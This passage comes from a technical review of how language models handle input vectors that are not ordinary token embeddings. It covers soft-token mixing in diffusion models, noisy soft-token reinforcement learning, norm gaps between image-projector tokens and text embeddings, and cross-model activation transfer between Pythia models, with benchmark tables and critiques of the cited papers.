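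$$e_{\text{soft}} = \lVert e_{\text{mask}}\rVert\left[\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat e_{\text{mask}} + \frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat m\right]$$

The hats mark vectors rescaled to length 1. If the two vectors are at right angles and $\lambda = 0.3$, the input turns by 27 degrees, whatever the length of $m$.

They tested four models without training them. When Dream-7B filled four positions per step, it solved 17.68% of the programming problems in HumanEval with plain masks, 23.78% with straight-line mixing and 32.32% with rotation. But on GSM8K with eight positions per step, LLaDA scored 36.77% with either plain masks or rotation.

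Two variants separate length from direction. One rotates the mask embedding and gives it the length of $m$. The other mixes along a straight line and then rescales the result to the mask embedding's length.

| Model and test | Rotation, mask length | Rotation, length of $m$ | Straight line, mask length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, MATH500 | 22.40% | 21.20% | 16.40% |
| Dream, HumanEval | 50.61% | 50.00% | 50.00% |
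| LLaDA, MATH500 | 23.60% | 22.60% | 21.80% |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 45.12% | 41.46% | 42.07% |
| LLaDA 1.5, MATH500 | 24.00% | 21.80% | 21.20% |
| LLaDA 1.5, HumanEval | 43.90% | 39.63% | 37.80% |

The full method did best in every row, although HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a three-point gap is about five problems. The method in the last column is also similar to the full method, because both methods with the mask's length move along the same arc and differ only in how far a given $\lambda$ takes them. If $m$ is 1.35 times as long as the mask embedding, $\lambda = 0.3$ turns the input by about 30 degrees with straight-line mixing and 27 with rotation. A slightly different $\lambda$ might close much of the gap in LLaDA.

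On 70 short prompts, Kawamura and colleagues also compared these models' predictions from soft tokens with two averages of their predictions from each possible choice of discrete tokens. The soft-token predictions were closer to the geometric average than to the ordinary one. If one choice gives a word a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.0001, the ordinary average is 0.25, but the geometric average is 0.007 before rescaling. Soft tokens therefore seem to suppress words that conflict with any strong candidate, which would help prevent answers like "Harry Wars".

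Another remedy is to train the model on the mixed embeddings. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models*, note that adding the candidate average to the mask embedding gives an input with the wrong norm, so they interpolate linearly between the two instead. The weight on the candidate average, $\lambda$, is the entropy of the probabilities divided by its maximum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an even split between two candidates gives a $\lambda$ of only 0.06, so most inputs stay close to the mask embedding. Training on about 300 million tokens raised accuracy by 4 to 11 points.

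### Training with noisy soft tokens

Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts at the same problem so that it can reward the better ones, but plain Soft Thinking produces the same reasoning every time. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) adds Gaussian noise about a third as long as a typical embedding to vary the reasoning. Noise of this length at right angles to an embedding turns it by 18 degrees and almost always takes it out of the convex hull. Training remained stable even with noise as long as the embeddings.

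Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters were trained in three ways, using ordinary tokens, noisy mixtures of embeddings, or "fuzzy" tokens, each almost exactly a single embedding with noise added. The table shows MATH-500 results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GSM8K, which has easier problems. All the models reasoned in ordinary tokens when tested.

| Training | Solved in one greedy attempt | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
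|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary tokens | 34.6% | 72.4% |
| Fuzzy tokens | 42.6% | 83.2% |
| Noisy mixtures | 43.5% | 84.8% |

Ordinary training made this model worse on the harder test, and training with noise avoided that. Fuzzy tokens did nearly as well as mixtures, so most of the benefit seems to come from the noise. When the training problems came from MATH itself, ordinary training did best on single attempts (49.1%, against 48.5% and 44.5%) but still did worst over 32 attempts. Across the experiments, the trained models, including those trained on soft inputs, generally did best when they reasoned in ordinary tokens.

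Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, argue that adding noise to an embedding may produce a vector that no mixture of tokens could, and that training cannot trace the noise's effect back to particular probabilities. They instead add Gumbel noise to the log probabilities, which keeps every input in the convex hull of the token embeddings. Averaged over three models, their method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 0.13 points on single attempts and by 2.19 points over 32 attempts.

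The method worked only with mixtures close to single tokens. Zheng and colleagues used a Gumbel temperature of 0.1 and dropped the least likely tokens, which together held 5% of the probability. Training collapsed when they raised the temperature to 0.25 or kept every token. If two tokens' scores differ by 0.5 after the noise is added, their weights are about 99% and 1% at a temperature of 0.1, and 88% and 12% at 0.25.

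They attribute the collapse to soft tokens that left the space of embeddings the model had learned. Their evidence is indirect, because they show only that the trained model's predictions moved far from the original model's, which can happen in any failed training run. The soft tokens also cannot have left the convex hull of the embeddings, since the inputs in both collapsed runs were still weighted averages of embeddings. Such mixtures do not always harm performance. Wu and colleagues used them at a temperature of 0.5 in models without further training and got slightly better results than with ordinary sampling. The collapse may therefore depend on how training changes a model that repeatedly receives its own mixtures, and not just on how unusual each mixture is.

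## Vectors from another network

Soft tokens are mixtures of embeddings that the model already has. A vector from a different network has no connection to those embeddings, so its length and direction can both be wrong. Researchers usually train a small module to convert one network's vectors into inputs for the other. Most models that accept images work this way.

### How a projector turns an image into tokens

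A vision-language model combines a language model with a vision encoder, a network that divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each. These vectors usually have a different number of entries from the language model's embeddings. A projector, often a single matrix or a small MLP, converts each patch vector $v_i$ into an image token $p_i$. The language model then receives the sequence

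$$[\,p_1, \dots, p_m,\; e_1, \dots, e_n\,], \qquad p_i = \mathrm{proj}(v_i)$$

where the $e$ terms are the embeddings of the text. Text positions can attend to the image tokens just as they attend to earlier words.

Training adjusts the projector so that the language model predicts captions or answers well. This objective does not require image tokens to have the same norm as text embeddings, and after training their norms are usually much larger. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured the average norms in four models.

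| Model | Image vectors before the projector | Image tokens after the projector | Text embeddings | Ratio after the projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 | 0.86 | 66 |
| Kimi-VL | 138 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 5.7 |

Every model except LLaVA-1.5 has a normalisation step inside its projector, so normalising there does not guarantee matching norms. Token norms also vary greatly within a single model. In LLaVA-1.5, the standard deviation of the image-token norms (45.6) is larger than their mean.

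Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found norm gaps of one to two orders of magnitude in many of the nine models they built from three language models and three vision encoders. Some image tokens in the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions had norms above 100,000. In each model, the token with the largest norm had large values in all its entries, not just a few.

### Do long image tokens turn too slowly?

Li and colleagues argue that long image tokens adapt too little as they pass through the language model. If a sublayer adds an update of length $C$ at an angle $\phi$ to a state $h$, the state turns by an angle $\theta$, where

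$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\phi}{\lVert h\rVert + C\cos\phi}$$

Pre-norm models normalise the input to each sublayer, so Li and colleagues assume that the sublayer's update has the same length $C$ for image and text tokens. If $C = 0.5$ and the update is at right angles to the state, it turns a text state of length 1 by 27 degrees and an image state of length 40 by 0.7 degrees.

The measurements partly fit this prediction. In models with an ordinary projector, image tokens changed direction less than text tokens from one layer to the next. The difference was larger in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which have the largest norm gaps, than in the Kimi and GLM models.

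Ovis 2.5 does not fit this pattern. It represents image patches with a learned visual vocabulary whose entries have an average norm of 64, compared with 1.38 for its text embeddings, yet its image and text tokens turned at almost the same rate. Li and colleagues suggest that the visual vocabulary itself prevents the problem, but the formula depends only on lengths and angles, so the vocabulary could matter only by changing those. Either the sublayers add longer updates at image positions, contrary to the assumption about $C$, or the actual inputs are shorter than the vocabulary entries. The second is possible if Ovis averages several entries for each patch, because averaging shortens vectors.

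Li and colleagues also offer a proof that unequal turning weakens the attention from text to images. They assume that updates turn states in random directions, so at each layer the expected cosine between an image state and a text state shrinks by the factor

$$\cos\theta_{\text{image}}\,\cos\theta_{\text{text}}$$

They show that, for a fixed product of the angles' tangents, this factor is largest when the two angles are equal. But shortening the image tokens changes that product. In the example above, shortening the image token to length 1 lowers the factor from 0.89 to 0.80, so by this formula, matching the norms would make the similarity decay faster. Random turning is also a poor model of trained layers, which may turn related states towards each other. Long image tokens could still miss useful updates, but the proof does not establish this.

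### Matching the norms during training

The proposed fix adds a normalisation layer after the projector. Its gains start at $T/\sqrt{D}$, where $T$ is the average norm of the text embeddings and $D$ is the number of entries, so the image tokens initially have the same norm as the average text embedding. For Llama 3.2 3B, each gain starts at about 0.02. Such small gains shrink the training signal that reaches the projector and the vision encoder. Li and colleagues therefore tried a second version that divides this signal by the average gain to restore its size.

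They trained models based on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B with each version. The table averages five of their tests with images.

| Language model | No matching | Norm matching | Norm matching with restored training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.2 | 59.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.7 | 63.7 | 64.8 |

The benefit was clear for Llama. Qwen gained only one point, and this gain may not be reliable because Li and colleagues used a single random seed.

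Llama's largest gain was on MMLU, where accuracy rose from 45.2% to 53.2%. MMLU contains no images, so the length of the image tokens cannot directly affect the model's answers. The matching must have changed what the language model learned during training, perhaps by reducing how much its weights had to change to handle images. This is evidence that the mismatch can harm training, but it does not show that a finished model handles long image tokens badly.

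The added layer also makes all image tokens nearly equal in length, which could help on its own. Benchmark scores from a model whose added layer starts with ordinary gains of 1 could separate this effect from that of matching the text norm. Li and colleagues trained such a layer but compared only its learned parameters. Its average gain was still 0.96 after the first training stage. In the matched version, the average gain roughly doubled, from 0.02 to 0.04, so training did not keep the image tokens at exactly the length of text embeddings.

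### Why long image tokens can still work

Vision-language models train with this mismatch and can perform well despite it. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) studied frozen language models that received image, video or audio tokens from a small trained network. These tokens had larger norms than text tokens and changed less from layer to layer. Normalisation inside each layer brought the norms much closer together, and both kinds of token activated largely the same weights.

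Shukor and Cord also found that skipping the MLP computation for many image tokens reduced performance only slightly. The model may therefore need few of the updates to which large-norm tokens respond weakly. This result does not rule out the slow-turning argument, because a model that had already learned to compensate for unresponsive tokens would also lose little performance.

Krojer and colleagues used *LatentLens*, a method that shares its name with Yang and colleagues' paper on latent feedback, to test what image tokens represent. They ran about three million short image descriptions through a language model and stored the hidden states at several layers. For each image token, they found the stored states with the highest cosine similarity, and a judge model checked whether the corresponding words described the image. On average across 15 models and all the layers they studied, 68% of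 image tokens had a suitable description among the five closest matches. The figure was 32% when they compared the tokens with input embeddings and 24% when they used the output matrix.

Three of the models had much lower scores at some layers. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced these drops to a few stored states that were the closest match for most image tokens, whatever the image showed. Standardising each coordinate removed the drops and raised the scores to about 50–80% at every layer.

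Cosine similarity ignores length, so these results show that many image tokens point in meaningful directions despite their large norms. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the model uses that meaning. The share of interpretable tokens also depends on the training task. It fell by 34 percentage points when they trained a projector only to help the model identify whether an object was at the top or bottom of an image.

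Image tokens entering the first layer tended to resemble text states from the middle of the model, often around layers 8 to 16. They also changed little afterwards. Their cosine similarity to their starting state often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Krojer and colleagues' explanation is that image tokens arrive already processed and need little further change. Li and colleagues' formula predicts the same stability from vector length alone. Shortening the image token vectors in a trained model without changing their direction would help separate the two explanations.

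If image tokens resemble middle-layer states, text embeddings may be the wrong standard for their norms. The best input scale for the natural language autoencoders was also close to the norms of middle-layer activations. A projector trained through the language model's predictions can learn to produce vectors with such norms without anyone setting the scale.

### Extra tokens 36 times too long

Farazi and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B four extra tokens, called a prefix, between the image tokens and the question. A separate network produced the prefix by comparing regions of the image and representing how they were related. During training, the language model's original weights stayed frozen while a small set of added weights was updated.

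The raw prefix tokens had a norm of about 24.6, roughly 36 times the average text embedding's 0.68, and this gap broke the model's text generation. But LLaVA-1.5's image tokens have an average norm of 40 in Li and colleagues' measurements, so the prefix tokens were shorter than the average image token in the same sequence. A vector's length relative to text embeddings therefore isn't enough to predict whether it will cause damage. The model had learned to use its image tokens through much more extensive training.

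Farazi and colleagues reject the explanation that the prefix caused the damage by taking over attention, because LLaVA's language model applies RMSNorm before it computes queries and keys, which removes the excess length. Without RMSNorm, the prefix's keys could be 36 times too long. Their attention scores, which are dot products with queries, would then be 36 times as large, and the prefix could receive nearly all the attention. Li and colleagues also cite this normalization against Qi and colleagues (2025), who had blamed problems with long image tokens on the way models encode positions in queries and keys.

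RMSNorm does not make all keys equally long, because the learned weights lengthen some directions more than others. *OScaR* (2026) shows that in some models, the norms of queries, keys and values differ clearly between image and text tokens. Direct measurements of attention still support Farazi and colleagues in this case. The four prefix positions received about 36 times as much attention as an average position when they held zero vectors, but only 11 times as much when they held the raw prefix at full strength. The long vectors therefore did not saturate attention.

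Farazi and colleagues instead attribute the damage to the residual stream, where later layers can barely change a state with such a large norm. Other positions therefore read nearly the same direction from the prefix at every layer.

### What norm matching repaired

Some versions of the model had a gate, a learned number that multiplied the prefix and started at zero. Others received the prefix at full strength during training, except when it was randomly omitted. The table shows accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations in photographs. The gated models answered 1,000 questions about relations and the ungated models answered 2,000 general questions, so results are comparable only within a row or between rows with the same kind of training.

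| Prefix | Training | Prefix set to zero | Prefix at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Gated | 50.7% | 12.2% |
| Norm-matched | Gated | 49.9% | 53.3% |
| Raw | Ungated | 59.0% | 50.4% |
| Norm-matched | Ungated | 60.8% | 48.5% |

Norm matching made the clearest difference in the two gated models. Their gates had stayed small during training, so neither model had learned to handle a prefix at full strength. The raw prefix ruined most of their answers, and matching its norm prevented this.

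In the ungated models, the norm-matched prefix lowered the score by 12.3 points and the raw prefix lowered it by 8.6. Farazi and colleagues call the drop after matching "milder", but it was larger. Training with the raw prefix at full strength may have let the models adapt to its norm.

The same ungated, norm-matched prefix raised accuracy by 9.3 points on SugarCrepe, where the model chooses between two captions by comparing their probabilities. Farazi and colleagues suggest that a distortion common to both captions cancels out in this comparison but can still disrupt a generated answer.

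At 0.3 times the matched length, the prefix no longer lowered the GQA score (61.5%, against 60.8% with zeros) and still raised SugarCrepe by 1.7 points, a smaller gain than at the full matched length.

Reversing the prefix gives better evidence about what causes the remaining loss of accuracy. With the prefix at its full matched length but in the opposite direction, accuracy on GQA was 61.2%, 12 points lower than in the original direction. Both versions had the same length, so the difference depended on direction. Reversing the raw prefix also lowered accuracy, from 50.4% to 31.4%. Norm matching thus removed a problem that affected both directions, leaving a response to the particular direction the model had trained with.

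### Why the learned gate closes

Training should set how much of the prefix the gate admits. The gate's final absolute value was at most 0.018 in all 15 runs on Qwen2-VL-7B and at most 0.006 in three runs on InternVL3-8B. In LLaVA, the gate ended at 0.005 with the raw prefix and between −0.36 and 0.19 with various norm-matched prefixes.

Farazi and colleagues give two reasons. The first applies when training compares a right caption with a wrong one for the same image. The prefix depends only on the image, so both captions receive the same injected vector $b$. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the two captions' scores and $\gamma$ controls the gate, then at $\gamma = 0$

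$$\frac{\partial (s^+ - s^-)}{\partial \gamma} = \Delta \cdot b$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores' sensitivities to the model's state. If $\Delta$ has no consistent relation to $b$, the products average out over many images and training has no reason to open the gate. On 120 caption pairs, the average gradient was 0.7 with a standard error of 3.5, so they could not distinguish it from zero.

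This argument does not apply to most of the models, which were trained on ordinary next-token prediction. For these, Farazi and colleagues suggest that the prefix makes predictions worse as it grows, which pushes the gate back towards zero. They tried to measure this effect, but the standard error was about 66 times as large as the estimate, so the evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence that the gates close.

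A prefix can affect the model's answers even when its gate is small. At its learned gate of 0.005, the raw prefix lowered accuracy on relational questions by 6.7 points. Assuming the norm of 24.6 given above, this gate would leave tokens only about a fifth as long as the average text embedding, but the first RMSNorm brings them close to full size. Reversing the gate's sign raised accuracy by 2.8 points instead, so the effect again depended on direction. By contrast, a norm-matched prefix with a gate of −0.36 changed accuracy on these questions by only 0.1 points. Setting the prefix to zero and measuring the difference is therefore a better test of the prefix's effect than the gate's value.

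### Activations translated between Pythia models

A translator can also connect two language models. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) inserted hidden states from Pythia-160M into Pythia-410M, at about two thirds of each model's depth. Both models read the same question and context with the same tokeniser, so their token positions match exactly.

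The translator was a linear map trained to reproduce the larger model's states scaled to length 1. The translated and real states had an average cosine similarity of 0.97, but the translated states had an average norm of 0.85, compared with 68.70 for the real ones. This 81-fold gap came from the choice of training target, so it doesn't measure how different the two models naturally are.

The table shows the share of 396 questions for which the output contained the right answer. These questions require several reasoning steps, and the larger model answered few of them correctly even without intervention.

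| State used in the larger model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Original state, no injection | 8.84% |
| Original plus translated state, scale 0.01 | 9.26% |
| Blend with the translated state, weight 0.30 | 4.88% |
| Translated state, original length | 0.25% |
| Translated state, corrected length | 0.76% |
| Random vector, corrected length | 0.00% |
| Zero vector | 0.25% |
| The larger model's own state, reinserted | 8.84% |

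Adding the translated state to the original tests whether it can help without replacing the original. The difference from no injection was 0.42 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.42 to 1.26). But the translated vector was scaled by only 0.01. At its original length, its relative strength would be about 0.0001, enough to turn the state by at most 0.007 degrees. Even if Zhang and Xin had first corrected its length, the turn would be no more than about 0.6 degrees. Addition looks harmless because it barely changes the state, so the result is weak evidence about whether the translated state is usable.

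Blending, which replaces part of the original state with the translated vector, halved the accuracy. How to interpret the blend depends on the translated vector's length. If its norm is 0.85, a 30% blend practically just shortens the original state by 30%. If its norm is 68.70, the blend would also noticeably change the state's direction, provided the two vectors point in different directions.

If the other network's vector completely replaces the larger model's state without being rescaled, the new state is far too short. Later layers can overwrite it almost immediately, and it did no better than a zero vector. Correcting the length leaves only the error in direction, but this raised accuracy by only half a percentage point. Accuracy was still 8.08 points below the model's original level, a loss of about 91%.

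Reinserting the larger model's own states left accuracy unchanged, so the insertion procedure did not cause the failure. Zhang and Xin also inserted translated states from other questions of the same length. The model answered 0.52% of questions correctly with these mismatched states and 0.76% with the matched ones, a difference of about one question in 396. Zhang and Xin interpret the 0.52% score as evidence that the match between state and question matters, but the difference is too small to show that matched states worked any better.

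A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees, less than the roughly 40 degrees that the plateaus around natural states in GPT-2 small extended in random directions. However, Zhang and Xin replaced the states of the whole prompt, so errors at many positions could combine. The translation errors may also lie in directions that the model is especially sensitive to. If all real states share a large common component, a translator can achieve a high cosine by reproducing it while losing the smaller differences that distinguish one token from another. Rotating the larger model's own states by 13 degrees in random directions at every position would show whether an error of this size is enough to explain the collapse.

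The experiment also gave the translated states little chance to improve the answers. The larger model already had the full question and context, so the smaller model had no additional text to draw on. An image projector, by contrast, supplies information that the language model lacks and is trained to improve the language model's predictions. Zhang and Xin's translator was trained only to imitate hidden states, so its training did not account for how errors affected the larger model's answer.
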